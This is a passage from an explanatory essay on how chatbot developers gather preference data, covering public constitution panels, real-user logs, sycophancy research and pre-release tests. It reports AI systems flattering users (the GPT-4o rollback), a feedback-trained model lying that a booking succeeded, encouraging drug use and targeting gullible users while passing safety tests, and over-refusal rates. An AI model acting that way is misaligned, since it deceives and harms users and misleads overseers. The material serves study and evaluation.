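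Blair and colleagues' main objection is that Polis relies on a single way of dividing people up. If the software splits them by how cautious they think a chatbot should be, it may miss a disagreement between religious and secular participants about something else. Their alternative uses every statement as a dividing line. To score statement X, it measures support for X among people who approved another statement and among those who didn't, repeats this for every other statement, and averages the results. In their tests, this method was much less sensitive to missing votes. Missing votes were an issue in Anthropic's exercise, where each person voted on only about one statement in seven or eight.

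### Turning votes into a constitution

Polis found two groups among the participants, with 708 and 386 members. To decide how many public statements to keep, the team counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 ideas. This made the two constitutions easier to compare, but it also based the public constitution's length on the company's.

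The cut-off was a consensus score of 0.723. With two groups, a statement needs roughly 85% agreement in each to reach that score, since 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72. Neither X nor Y in the example above would have passed. The rule is good at finding principles that almost nobody objects to, but it removes the questions on which people most need a decision. Some of the remaining principles, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities", are so general that they give a judge very little guidance.

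Huang and colleagues found low polarization overall and took this as a hopeful sign that public input could cross party lines. But I would expect general statements to produce low polarization.

 People of every party can agree that a chatbot should be fair, then disagree about whether a particular answer is.

The team also merged statements that made the same point, so that an idea wouldn't count several times just because several people had thought of it. For example, six statements about avoiding harm became three. The precaution was reasonable, but it discarded a clue about what mattered most to people, and every principle ended up with the same weight. Anthropic left the repetitions in its own constitution, which uses the word "harmless" six times.

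Other ideas were dropped because training couldn't put them into effect. The moderators removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, since the model had no way to report anything. Many current models can send emails and use other software, so a panel today could reasonably expect a decision on that question.

Finally, the team reworded the statements so that each principle began with words like "Choose the response that". One of the team's starting statements was "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity." In the constitution, this became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to provide information without high confidence". The original was a ban, but the new version only tells the judge how to rank answers, so the judge still has to prefer one even if both contain confident guesses.

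The participants also did not say what the model should do when principles in the constitution conflict, such as those that call for answers to be as helpful as possible and as cautious as possible. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model.

### What the public's constitution changed

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles described what the model should do, whereas Anthropic's focused on what it should avoid.

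The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the prompts and the human preference data used to make the models helpful. A developer copying the method would therefore still need to get preference data from another source.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
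| Helpfulness, judged by people | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, judged by people | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, which chess players also use. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons, so raters found the model with Anthropic's constitution very slightly more harmless. (The paper's table labels this score "harmfulness", but its text treats a higher number as better.)

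The public model did better on BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer. It had lower bias scores in all nine categories, and the improvement was particularly large on disability. That fits the constitution's emphasis, but the comparison involved only one model of each kind. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) later found almost identical BBQ scores for two models trained on quite different constitutions.

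More surprisingly, on the American survey questions that Santurkar's team had used, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group than the other model's. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their views, so agreement with opinion polls is a poor test of whether the panel got what it wanted.

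The models also differed in conversation. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists agree that it happened, and the other model refused to answer. The researchers wrote their prompts to bring out such differences, so this example doesn't show how often users would notice them.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. Paid raters from another company judged the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the original participants would have recognised their wishes in the model.

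### Asking people to judge answers

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries judge answers to sensitive prompts. It then compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. All participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their rankings. AI models had written three of the answers to represent different opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model's rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

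The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it looks. OpenAI points out that the model that applied the Spec had already learned from human preferences, which may partly explain why it agreed with people.

OpenAI tried two ways to turn disagreements into changes to the Spec. A researcher read the participants' explanations, and a model proposed new wording and tested it. The researcher noticed that participants wanted models to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this preference. Staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some and postponing or rejecting others. They were less willing to change the rules that rank highest in the Spec, so participants had the least influence over those rules. OpenAI didn't take the final wording back to the participants.

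OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, so a change to it can plausibly affect a model. But the 2025 announcement doesn't include a test of a model trained on the revised text, which leaves the seventh step undone.

Asking people to judge answers avoids some of the vagueness of general principles, because they can see what they are approving. But it also gives the organiser more control over the agenda. OpenAI's participants responded to prompts the company had chosen, while participants in Anthropic's exercise could raise subjects the organisers hadn't thought of.

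### Asking people to think it over

Meta has put more effort into discussion. In the community forums it has held with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants read briefing material, talk in small groups and question experts. They answer the same survey before and after, which lets the organisers see which opinions change once people know more. The forums produce percentages for and against various proposals, so somebody still has to turn these into principles or example answers that a model can learn from.

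Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to record people's reasons in a form that a model could use. Their "moral graph" starts with a difficult case. *OpenAI x DFT* reports on a first trial with 500 Americans, which OpenAI funded. One question in the trial was how a chatbot should respond to someone who wants advice about an abortion.

A chatbot interviews each participant and helps them describe what they would focus on in that situation. One person might want to help the user understand her own feelings, and another might want to point her to people she trusts. Other participants then read about someone who moved from the first approach to the second and say whether that person became wiser. If they say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second. A model would give the most weight to the values that many arrows lead to.

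Asking participants which values are wiser could settle some disagreements that Polis would leave out, since people who begin with different values may still agree on the answer. This depends on participants having a similar idea of wisdom. The chatbot also puts people's values into words, so its tendencies could affect the result. The trial produced only a graph, and training a model from it would take further work.

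OpenAI supported other experiments through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists difficulties in these experiments, including frequent shifts in public opinion, biased selection of participants and trouble combining views on polarizing issues.

### Panels since then

It is hard to find a panel from 2026 whose conclusions are known to have been used to train a model. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, where 40 citizens met in November 2025 and agreed on 20 proposals. The organisers also surveyed 734 residents. EPFL is one of the universities that developed Apertus, so it would be well placed to use such an assembly for training, but proposals about AI would need a lot of reworking before they could serve as instructions for an AI judge.

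Other work from 2026 is still at the proposal stage. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a "People's AI Constitution Council" to give the public a say in the documents that leading companies write. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that publicly funded national models have constitutions that citizens repeatedly draft, test, criticise and revise. It argues that a country without one will end up with the norms of the large AI companies.

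Bell and colleagues trained a model on principles from the public without convening a panel. They took what PRISM's participants had written about how AI should behave, and the reasons annotators gave for their choices in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and had AI models turn these comments into a constitution of ten principles. For comparison, they made another constitution by having a model guess the principles behind people's choices without seeing their reasons.

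They trained a small Mistral model on each and gave both 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers counted harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the first model's answers and 37% of the second's. The two models scored nearly the same on standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the constitution made no difference.

### Who accepts the invitation

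Even a carefully balanced panel contains only people who agreed to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, studied how the use of AI affects that decision. In February 2025, they gave each of 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of six tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. They randomly attributed three tasks to AI and three to humans, and asked how interested the person would be in joining such a discussion.

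Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, a small average effect of about 0.15 standard deviations. People who saw serious risks in AI were more reluctant, while those who saw large benefits showed little or no reluctance. Respondents particularly disliked having AI summarise and organise arguments, which is what many organisers most want to use it for. They minded AI fact-checking much less.

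This matters for a panel on how AI should behave, because the panel could lose the people most worried about AI. Income and education made no clear difference to interest in taking part, so a sample could match the census on both and still contain too many AI enthusiasts. Reweighting would help only if the organiser had asked about attitudes to AI. The study measured stated interest, and actual attendance might follow a different pattern, but asking two or three questions about AI at recruitment takes little effort.

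The risk varies with the design. Polis uses statistics to sort votes, and participants don't have to talk to an AI. The moral graph begins with a chatbot interview, which is likely to put off more of the people who distrust chatbots.

### Principles or choices?

The argument for a panel is that people's considered judgments are a better target than their immediate reactions. Someone comparing two answers may choose the one that flatters them, but hardly anyone would write a rule telling a chatbot to agree with users who are wrong. The American participants repeatedly asked for honesty and facts.

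Panels also raise problems that rarely occur in ordinary conversations. Bell and colleagues counted how often certain themes appeared in PRISM's statements of principle and in the HelpSteer2 annotators' reasons for preferring an answer.

| Theme | Statements of principle | Reasons for choosing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.1% | 25.1% |
| Tone | 25.5% | 3.6% |
| Fairness | 11.5% | 0.7% |
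| Safety | 10.7% | 2.5% |
| Directness | 8.3% | 14.2% |

If a model already behaves fairly in most conversations, raters have little reason to mention fairness, and a developer who relies only on their comments might conclude that nobody cares about it. But the two columns come from different people doing different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't show that individuals changed their minds.

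A written target also has a practical advantage. *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a summary of the moral graph research, argues that developers can inspect an explicit list of values and trace unwanted behaviour back to it, which is much harder with a reward model.

The main objection is that stated principles are a poor guide to which answers people want, as the PRISM results suggested. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to OpenAI's 2025 exercise, used criteria that participants had written for individual prompts, and it suggests that even principles this specific have limits. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some people wanted only the advantages, while others wanted the answer to discuss the drawbacks for women.

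The researchers scored new answers to 140 prompts against these criteria and asked 982 people to rank the answers. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's average ranking more closely, with about 75% of pairs in the same order.

General principles would probably do worse, since they don't address the particular prompt. But part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among raters. If 65% of raters prefer the same answer in each pair, no single set of criteria can match individual choices more than 65% of the time. The answers were also hard to tell apart because they were rewrites of the same original.

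The objection is most convincing on matters of style and personal questions. Everyone on a panel could support respecting both family ties and personal independence, yet the panel could divide evenly on whether to lend money to a brother. The objection is less convincing where people's immediate choices are obviously flawed, as when they favor flattery, or where the answer affects people outside the conversation. A developer could reasonably take its rules on honesty and harm from a panel and use comparisons to decide length and tone.

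The developer could also have the panel vote on principles, then choose between pairs of answers to real questions and revise any principle that led to an answer they disliked. Participants should then vote on the complete constitution, because people who approve of each statement on Polis may not approve of the whole list. Bell and colleagues found that 41 of 51 people personally preferred one of their two constitutions to the other, but a separate group who rated the principles one at a time showed no significant preference for either set.

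## What goes missing without real users

Contractors, AI judges and public panels can help a developer decide which answers are better. But they can't fully show it how often people ask each kind of question, whether the advice worked, how someone's use of a chatbot changes over months, what people outside a recruiter's reach want, or how the model fails in situations nobody thought to test. Customers tend to reward answers that please them, so a developer without customers also avoids the danger of training on their ratings. OpenAI made ChatGPT noticeably worse in April 2025, probably in part by training on such ratings.

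### The mix of requests

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. Nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance, information or writing. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. Only about 4% of messages concerned programming, while nearly 11% asked ChatGPT to edit or criticise text the user supplied.

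Public preference datasets have a quite different mix of prompts. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) used a language model to label the prompts in four general datasets that developers often use to train open models. Between 37% and 51% of the prompts in each dataset sought information. Maths made up 17% of Ai2's Tulu 3 preference data and 29% of the ORPO dataset. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each accounted for 2–6%.

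These figures aren't strictly comparable because the two teams used different categories. For example, OpenAI's tutoring category, about 10% of messages, must include some maths homework. The comparison is clearest for editing, which makes up a much smaller share of the datasets than of real use.

A developer may have good reason to use a different mix, such as giving its model extra practice on subjects where it is weak. But Djuhera and colleagues compared the datasets using tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and following instructions. A developer that chose its data by those scores could easily overlook how well its model edits a letter of apology.

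Companies with customers publish enough for others to make a first estimate of the mix of requests that users make, but that estimate goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT. After the company released a new image model in April 2026, requests to make, analyse or find images and other media rose to 7.8% of messages, and to more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. The figures also describe only one kind of customer. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and the coding tool Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use. A non-profit building an assistant for town halls would still have to ask them how they would use it.

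Knowing which tasks users bring doesn't reveal which values those tasks involve. Someone who wants help with a wedding speech may care mostly about honesty or mostly about tact. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the values that came up in 308,210 real conversations with Anthropic's Claude and arranges them in a four-level hierarchy. A developer can use this list to look for values missing from its own dataset, though its users may not raise those values as often as Claude's did.

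### Whether the advice worked

A contractor who compares two answers to "Should I lend my brother money?" never learns whether the brother paid it back. A bad answer can do much more harm when the question is medical. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) cites surveys in which a third of American adults reported using chatbots for health questions, and one in eight adolescents and young adults had sought mental-health advice from them.

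Companies with customers rarely learn the final outcome either, but they see what people write next. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much these follow-up messages add. They took 1,000 answers that users had criticised in public chat logs and asked two models to improve each one, first without the criticism and then with it. Another model checked whether the new answer dealt with the user's complaint.

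| Model improving the answer | Dealt with the complaint without seeing it | Dealt with it after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The researchers picked out the cases in which only the version informed by the complaint had fixed the problem. They asked a stronger Gemini model to compare the two versions without showing it the complaint. The judge, which could also call a tie, chose the corrected answer 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both versions and 54% of the time when Qwen had. This is a problem for a developer that hopes to replace users with an AI judge, because the judge often missed the faults that a user had to point out. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the same weakness explains why earlier researchers, including Liu's team, found users' feedback disappointing as training material.

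The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the checking model's verdicts on the real conversations agreed only modestly with a person's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Agreement was 0.81 in a second experiment, where the researchers planted errors in good answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect. Feedback in that experiment raised the repair rate from 86% to 96% for Gemini and from 43% to 78% for Qwen, so the direction of the result seems sound.

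About half of the complaints in the logs were no use for general training, according to the model that sorted them. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions being vegan, for example, that doesn't make the first recipe a bad answer for everybody else.

Many dissatisfied users never complain. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot exchanges that went badly for the user, 11.5% of cases contained an explicit complaint, while in 39.7% the user tried to repair the conversation. Answers that were too long, misread the request or left the task unfinished accounted for 63.8% of cases, and factual errors for only 6.8%. A contractor whose rubric focuses on accuracy would spend most of their time looking for factual errors, the rarer problem.

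### Long relationships and repeated questions

Most preference records cover a single exchange, but people return to a chatbot for months and tell it more about themselves. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations, the latest from February 2026. For 449 long-term users, they compared the first three active months with the last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which the user mainly expressed feelings, views or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points overall, and it rose for 81% of these users.

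One of the researchers then read 100 of these conversations from each country. Nearly all of them also contained a request, and the personal details changed what the request meant. One Brazilian user pasted a verse of scripture and asked for an explanation, then described preparing for a religious role that poor health made hard to fulfil. A dataset of single prompts would probably have included only the question about the verse.

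*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), another study of donated histories, found that people used ChatGPT for a wider range of subjects over time, including health and mental health. A two-week trial with volunteers might therefore miss the most sensitive questions, which people don't ask until they are used to the product.

Long conversations also put pressure on a model. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) examined real health conversations and found that people repeatedly asked for the same information, left out important context, and asked leading questions that can prompt a model to agree. A developer can test whether its model gives in to one objection, as Blank and colleagues did with 11 objections, but imitating someone who returns to the same fear every evening for a month is much harder.

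Developers can study part of this problem without real users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) tested 14 models on questions containing claims that a good answer should challenge or qualify. Putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Earlier conversation with personal details also raised it, even when the details belonged to somebody else, whereas long impersonal text slightly lowered it. The test used synthetic users, so any developer could repeat it before release. But a developer can't use synthetic profiles to learn whether, over many months, people come to depend on a chatbot or stop asking their friends for advice.

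### People and languages that no recruiter reached

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found that broad categories can hide large local differences. When they sorted the conversations into OpenAI's own categories, the results looked much like OpenAI's global figures. They found the differences by then having software group each country's conversations by similarity, without fixed categories.

| Country | A common use | Share of conversations |
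|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Translating between Urdu and English | 7.2% |
| Nigeria | Current affairs | 7.0% |
| India | Earning money online | 5.7% |
| Brazil | Self-reflection and emotions | 5.5% |

Religious questions were a substantial group only in Nigeria and Pakistan. In OpenAI's scheme, questions about religious practice and about symptoms can both count as "practical guidance", so a developer working from the published totals wouldn't know to prepare for either.

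In India, 89% of the conversations in which people asked ChatGPT to carry out a task were in English, compared with 69% of the expressive ones, mostly because people discuss different subjects in different languages. A developer that tests only office tasks in English would be misled about how its model responds to an Indian user worried about an illness.

Synthetic prompts are a poor substitute for real users' prompts. *HumanMCP* (2026), a collection of requests that AI models wrote in the voices of different users, warns that it has too few typos, unfinished phrases and switches between languages. Recruiting people is better but can still leave out some users. Meta's annotators for Community Alignment, for example, all had to know some English.

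Customers are an unusual group too, so having them doesn't entirely solve the problem. People who can't afford the product or can't read its language don't appear in the logs, and those who gave up after one bad answer barely do. The donors in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study were people who do paid tasks online, and two-thirds of them were men. A developer without customers can at least recruit people whom existing chatbots serve badly.

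### Rare failures and new uses

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. A developer that tests it with 2,000 representative conversations has an 18% chance of seeing the fault at all (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰). A service that handles a million conversations a day will produce about 100 cases in that time. Somebody still has to notice them, but the evidence exists, and affected users may report the problem.

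Real users also reveal problems that a developer has no test for. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) describes a research assistant that adapts to each user. Its designers automatically measured more than ten aspects of personalisation. People who tried it were satisfied with 73% of the 1,044 items they judged. The designers sorted the complaints about the rest into nine common problems, none of which the automatic measures had detected. For instance, some users turned down a suggested action because they didn't trust the tool to carry it out properly.

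People also find new uses for a product after its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. OpenAI hadn't made such advice a priority, even with hundreds of millions of users. A developer without users would have been less likely to notice the change, though it could have read about it in the news.

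### Does human feedback teach models to flatter?

Many people assume that models flatter because raters like being agreed with. If so, a developer would face the same problem whether it used contractors or customers. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this idea on three public datasets in which people judged answers under different conditions:

- For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves.
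- In Chatbot Arena, real visitors asked their own questions and voted for an answer.
- For Community Alignment, paid annotators in five countries chose among four answers according to their own preferences.

The researchers used an AI grader to find the claims in each user's message and classify them as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to check. The grader then rated each answer on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. On a sample of 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of human judges 92% of the time on whether an answer agreed inappropriately.

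The main measure was a simple difference:

gap = share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable − share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

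In every dataset, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Where they differed, some of the preference for agreement was reasonable because the user was right. For valid factual claims, the gap in favor of agreement was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

The datasets differed most when agreement was inappropriate. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or a relationship, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment the annotators preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

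Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the general claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. They think the effect depends on who judges, which examples the judges see and what the instructions ask for. The evidence supports this, although the datasets also contain different questions and answers, so nobody can tell how much of the contrast comes from the judges. The researchers work at Meta, which created the dataset that came out best.

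Training can magnify even a small preference for agreeable answers. If two answers differed only in how agreeable they were, HH-RLHF's figures would give the more agreeable one odds of 35.5 to 24.9 of being preferred, excluding ties. Under the ideal DPO result with β at 0.1, training would multiply the model's odds of giving that answer rather than the other by about 35. Community Alignment's figures would multiply them by less than 3. Real answers differ in many other ways, so these numbers greatly exaggerate the likely effect, but they show why a developer should measure agreement in its data before training.

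The study also gives a developer without customers some reason for optimism about using contractors. As the stakes of a question rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Chatbot Arena's real visitors but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 among HH-RLHF's paid workers. Many Arena visitors were trying out models rather than seeking help, so they may not represent ordinary customers. Still, people with no personal stake in an answer may find it easier to prefer an unwelcome one.

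### How OpenAI's users helped to spoil GPT-4o

Users' approval is particularly hard to interpret because they choose whether to give it. Liu and colleagues analysed two public chat logs and found that praise was rare and that the requests leading to it were slightly more toxic than average. In some of the conversations they read, users praised the model for going along with requests it should have refused. A developer that trained on all praise would therefore reward the model for complying with some of these requests.

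OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It normally trained the model on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. For an April 2025 update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

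Simple arithmetic shows how an extra signal can change the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If w is the weight on user ratings, the totals are

honest: 1.0 + 0.2w; flattering: 0.7 + 0.9w.

The honest answer wins when w is below about 0.43, and the flattering one wins above that. OpenAI believes that something like this happened, and that its combined changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and the company didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

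OpenAI's tests before launch failed to stop the update. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of the ones used to approve launches measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence because the trial relied partly on the same kinds of approval that the model had just learned to win. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users had reacted positively.

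OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, attributes the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback". OpenAI later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

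### What happens when a model trains on approval alone

An earlier experiment showed that the results could be much worse than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users, repeating the training after each round of conversations.

In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling. In another setting, simulated users described temptations such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them to give in because they rewarded supportive replies.

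The researchers then made only some users responsive to this kind of encouragement. Their background text suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who checked 100 random conversations from such a model would find about two bad ones on average, and might easily dismiss them as accidents.

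Two precautions had limited success. Adding ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but raised the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using AI judges to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. Scores on standard sycophancy tests often changed little.

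Williams and colleagues designed the settings to reward manipulation, and they acknowledge that some of the simulated users were unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval can produce these behaviours, but it does not estimate how common they would be in a real product. Companies still have reason to take the result seriously, since Meta's engineers also found models of user reactions too easy to game.

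A model trained with an AI judge instead of real users can still learn to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 admirable-sounding values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. They trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher when the judges emphasised the values than when they played them down. Emphasising randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. A developer that tells its judge to reward "supportive" answers should therefore check whether the judge also rewards agreeing with users who are wrong.

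### Careless ratings

Users who are asked which of two answers is better may also click on one without reading either. A developer can catch careless contractors with hidden test questions, but it can't easily do this with customers, who ask their own questions. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a statistical solution.

The developer gets the two answers from different models, one of which is usually better. Let μ be the share of comparisons in which a careful user would choose model A, and let η be a particular user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always judges carefully. Then

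P(user chooses A) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2).

If μ is 74%, a fully attentive user will choose model A about 37 times in 50, while a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 will choose it about 27 times. The method starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users. It then estimates each user's attentiveness from their choices, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats the last two steps. Afterward, the developer can discard the choices of the least attentive users.

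Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each made 50 choices between two answers. They removed the 20% who seemed least attentive and trained a model on the remaining users' choices with DPO. In their four main tests, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by one to six percentage points. Filtering made no difference when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users then chose each answer equally often.

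The method has trouble with people who are careful but unusual. A user who chooses model A 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a μ of 60%, or mostly careless with a μ of 100%. To tell these apart, Cai and Li assume that μ is the same for everybody and that the developer knows it. A thoughtful user who consistently prefers model B's blunter style would look no more attentive than someone clicking at random, so the filter would remove that user's choices. It would also keep the choices of every attentive user who enjoys flattery. Neither problem could show up in the experiment's results, because a reward model made all the careful choices.

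### What usage data can justify

User ratings helped cause GPT-4o's sycophancy, but usage data and feedback also helped OpenAI discover it within days. Users' behaviour is good evidence of what they need and where a model fails them, but it is a much weaker basis for defining what the model should do.

Suppose a company finds in its logs that 3% of its users ask about stopping a prescribed medicine, and that many of them rephrase the question several times. The company has learned that it needs more prompts on this subject and that its current answers aren't working. If the same users prefer answers that encourage them to stop, the company has also learned something about them, but it shouldn't train the model to encourage them. It needs medical evidence to decide which answers are good.

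Users often know better than a developer what length, tone and format suit their purposes, and a company that overrides their ratings on these may just be imposing its own taste. If people keep asking for shorter answers, the developer should probably give them shorter answers. There is a stronger case for overriding ratings when users rate an answer before they can know whether it was right, as with the imaginary flight booking, or when they ask for reassurance about something false.

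Ratings also leave out anyone who is affected by an answer but didn't ask for it. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a model that helps doctors write clinical notes. The doctors are its users and might prefer brief notes that save time, but patients would suffer if those notes left out a symptom. A developer that has to recruit its raters anyway can include patients from the start.

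## Testing and filling the gaps before release

A developer without users has to rely on tests to decide whether a model is ready. Whoever decides should write down the pass marks before seeing any results, because a team that has spent a year on a model tends to find almost any score acceptable. Four tests check for faults that preference training often causes or fails to remove, and all four are practical to repeat on each serious candidate.

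### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. Training for safety can make over-refusal much worse. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smaller Apertus 1.5 model refused 3.6% of requests on the hard part of the OR-Bench test after learning from example answers, and 81.5% after alignment training. Some of those requests did deserve a refusal.

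XSTest, a common starting point, has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts (*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, 2026). A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the unsafe prompts, so the developer needs to compare refusal rates on both sets. The test is also fairly small, so a model that refuses 25 of the 250 safe prompts could plausibly have a true refusal rate anywhere from 6% to 14% on similar prompts.

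Counting refusals misses some of the differences between them. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-level scale, where a level 1 answer simply helps, a level 2 answer hedges or offers a safe alternative, and a level 5 answer scolds the user or ends the conversation. A worried parent would much rather get a level 2 answer than a level 5 one.

The developer should add prompts from its own field. For example, a wedding photographer might ask a town-hall assistant, "Where can I shoot in the park?" *Safety for Whom?* (2026) lists 18 types of harmless prompt that look dangerous, including figures of speech, professional questions, historical discussion and words that mean something else in another culture. The researchers used AI to write such prompts for training, then discarded any that the model failed to answer helpfully. A developer who uses this method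 to build a test must skip the last step, because it would remove the failures the test is meant to find.

### Giving in to pushback

Blank and colleagues' test, which uses 11 kinds of objection to challenge correct answers, needs no human judges. A developer with a single model to check can ask it a few thousand multiple-choice questions, keep 1,000 that it answers correctly and raise each objection to those answers. The results for each objection matter as well as the average, because an average success rate of 10% could hide one objection that works half the time.

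A model could pass this test by never changing its answers, but then users could not correct its mistakes. The developer should therefore include some questions that the model got wrong, have the user give the right answer with a reason, and check that the model changes its answer to match.

Factual questions also leave out the personal subjects where people most want agreement. To test these, the developer could write a few hundred messages in which someone describes a quarrel and hopes to hear that they were right, then rewrite each from the other person's side. If the model agrees with the speaker in both versions, it is probably flattering them.

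### Differences between groups and languages

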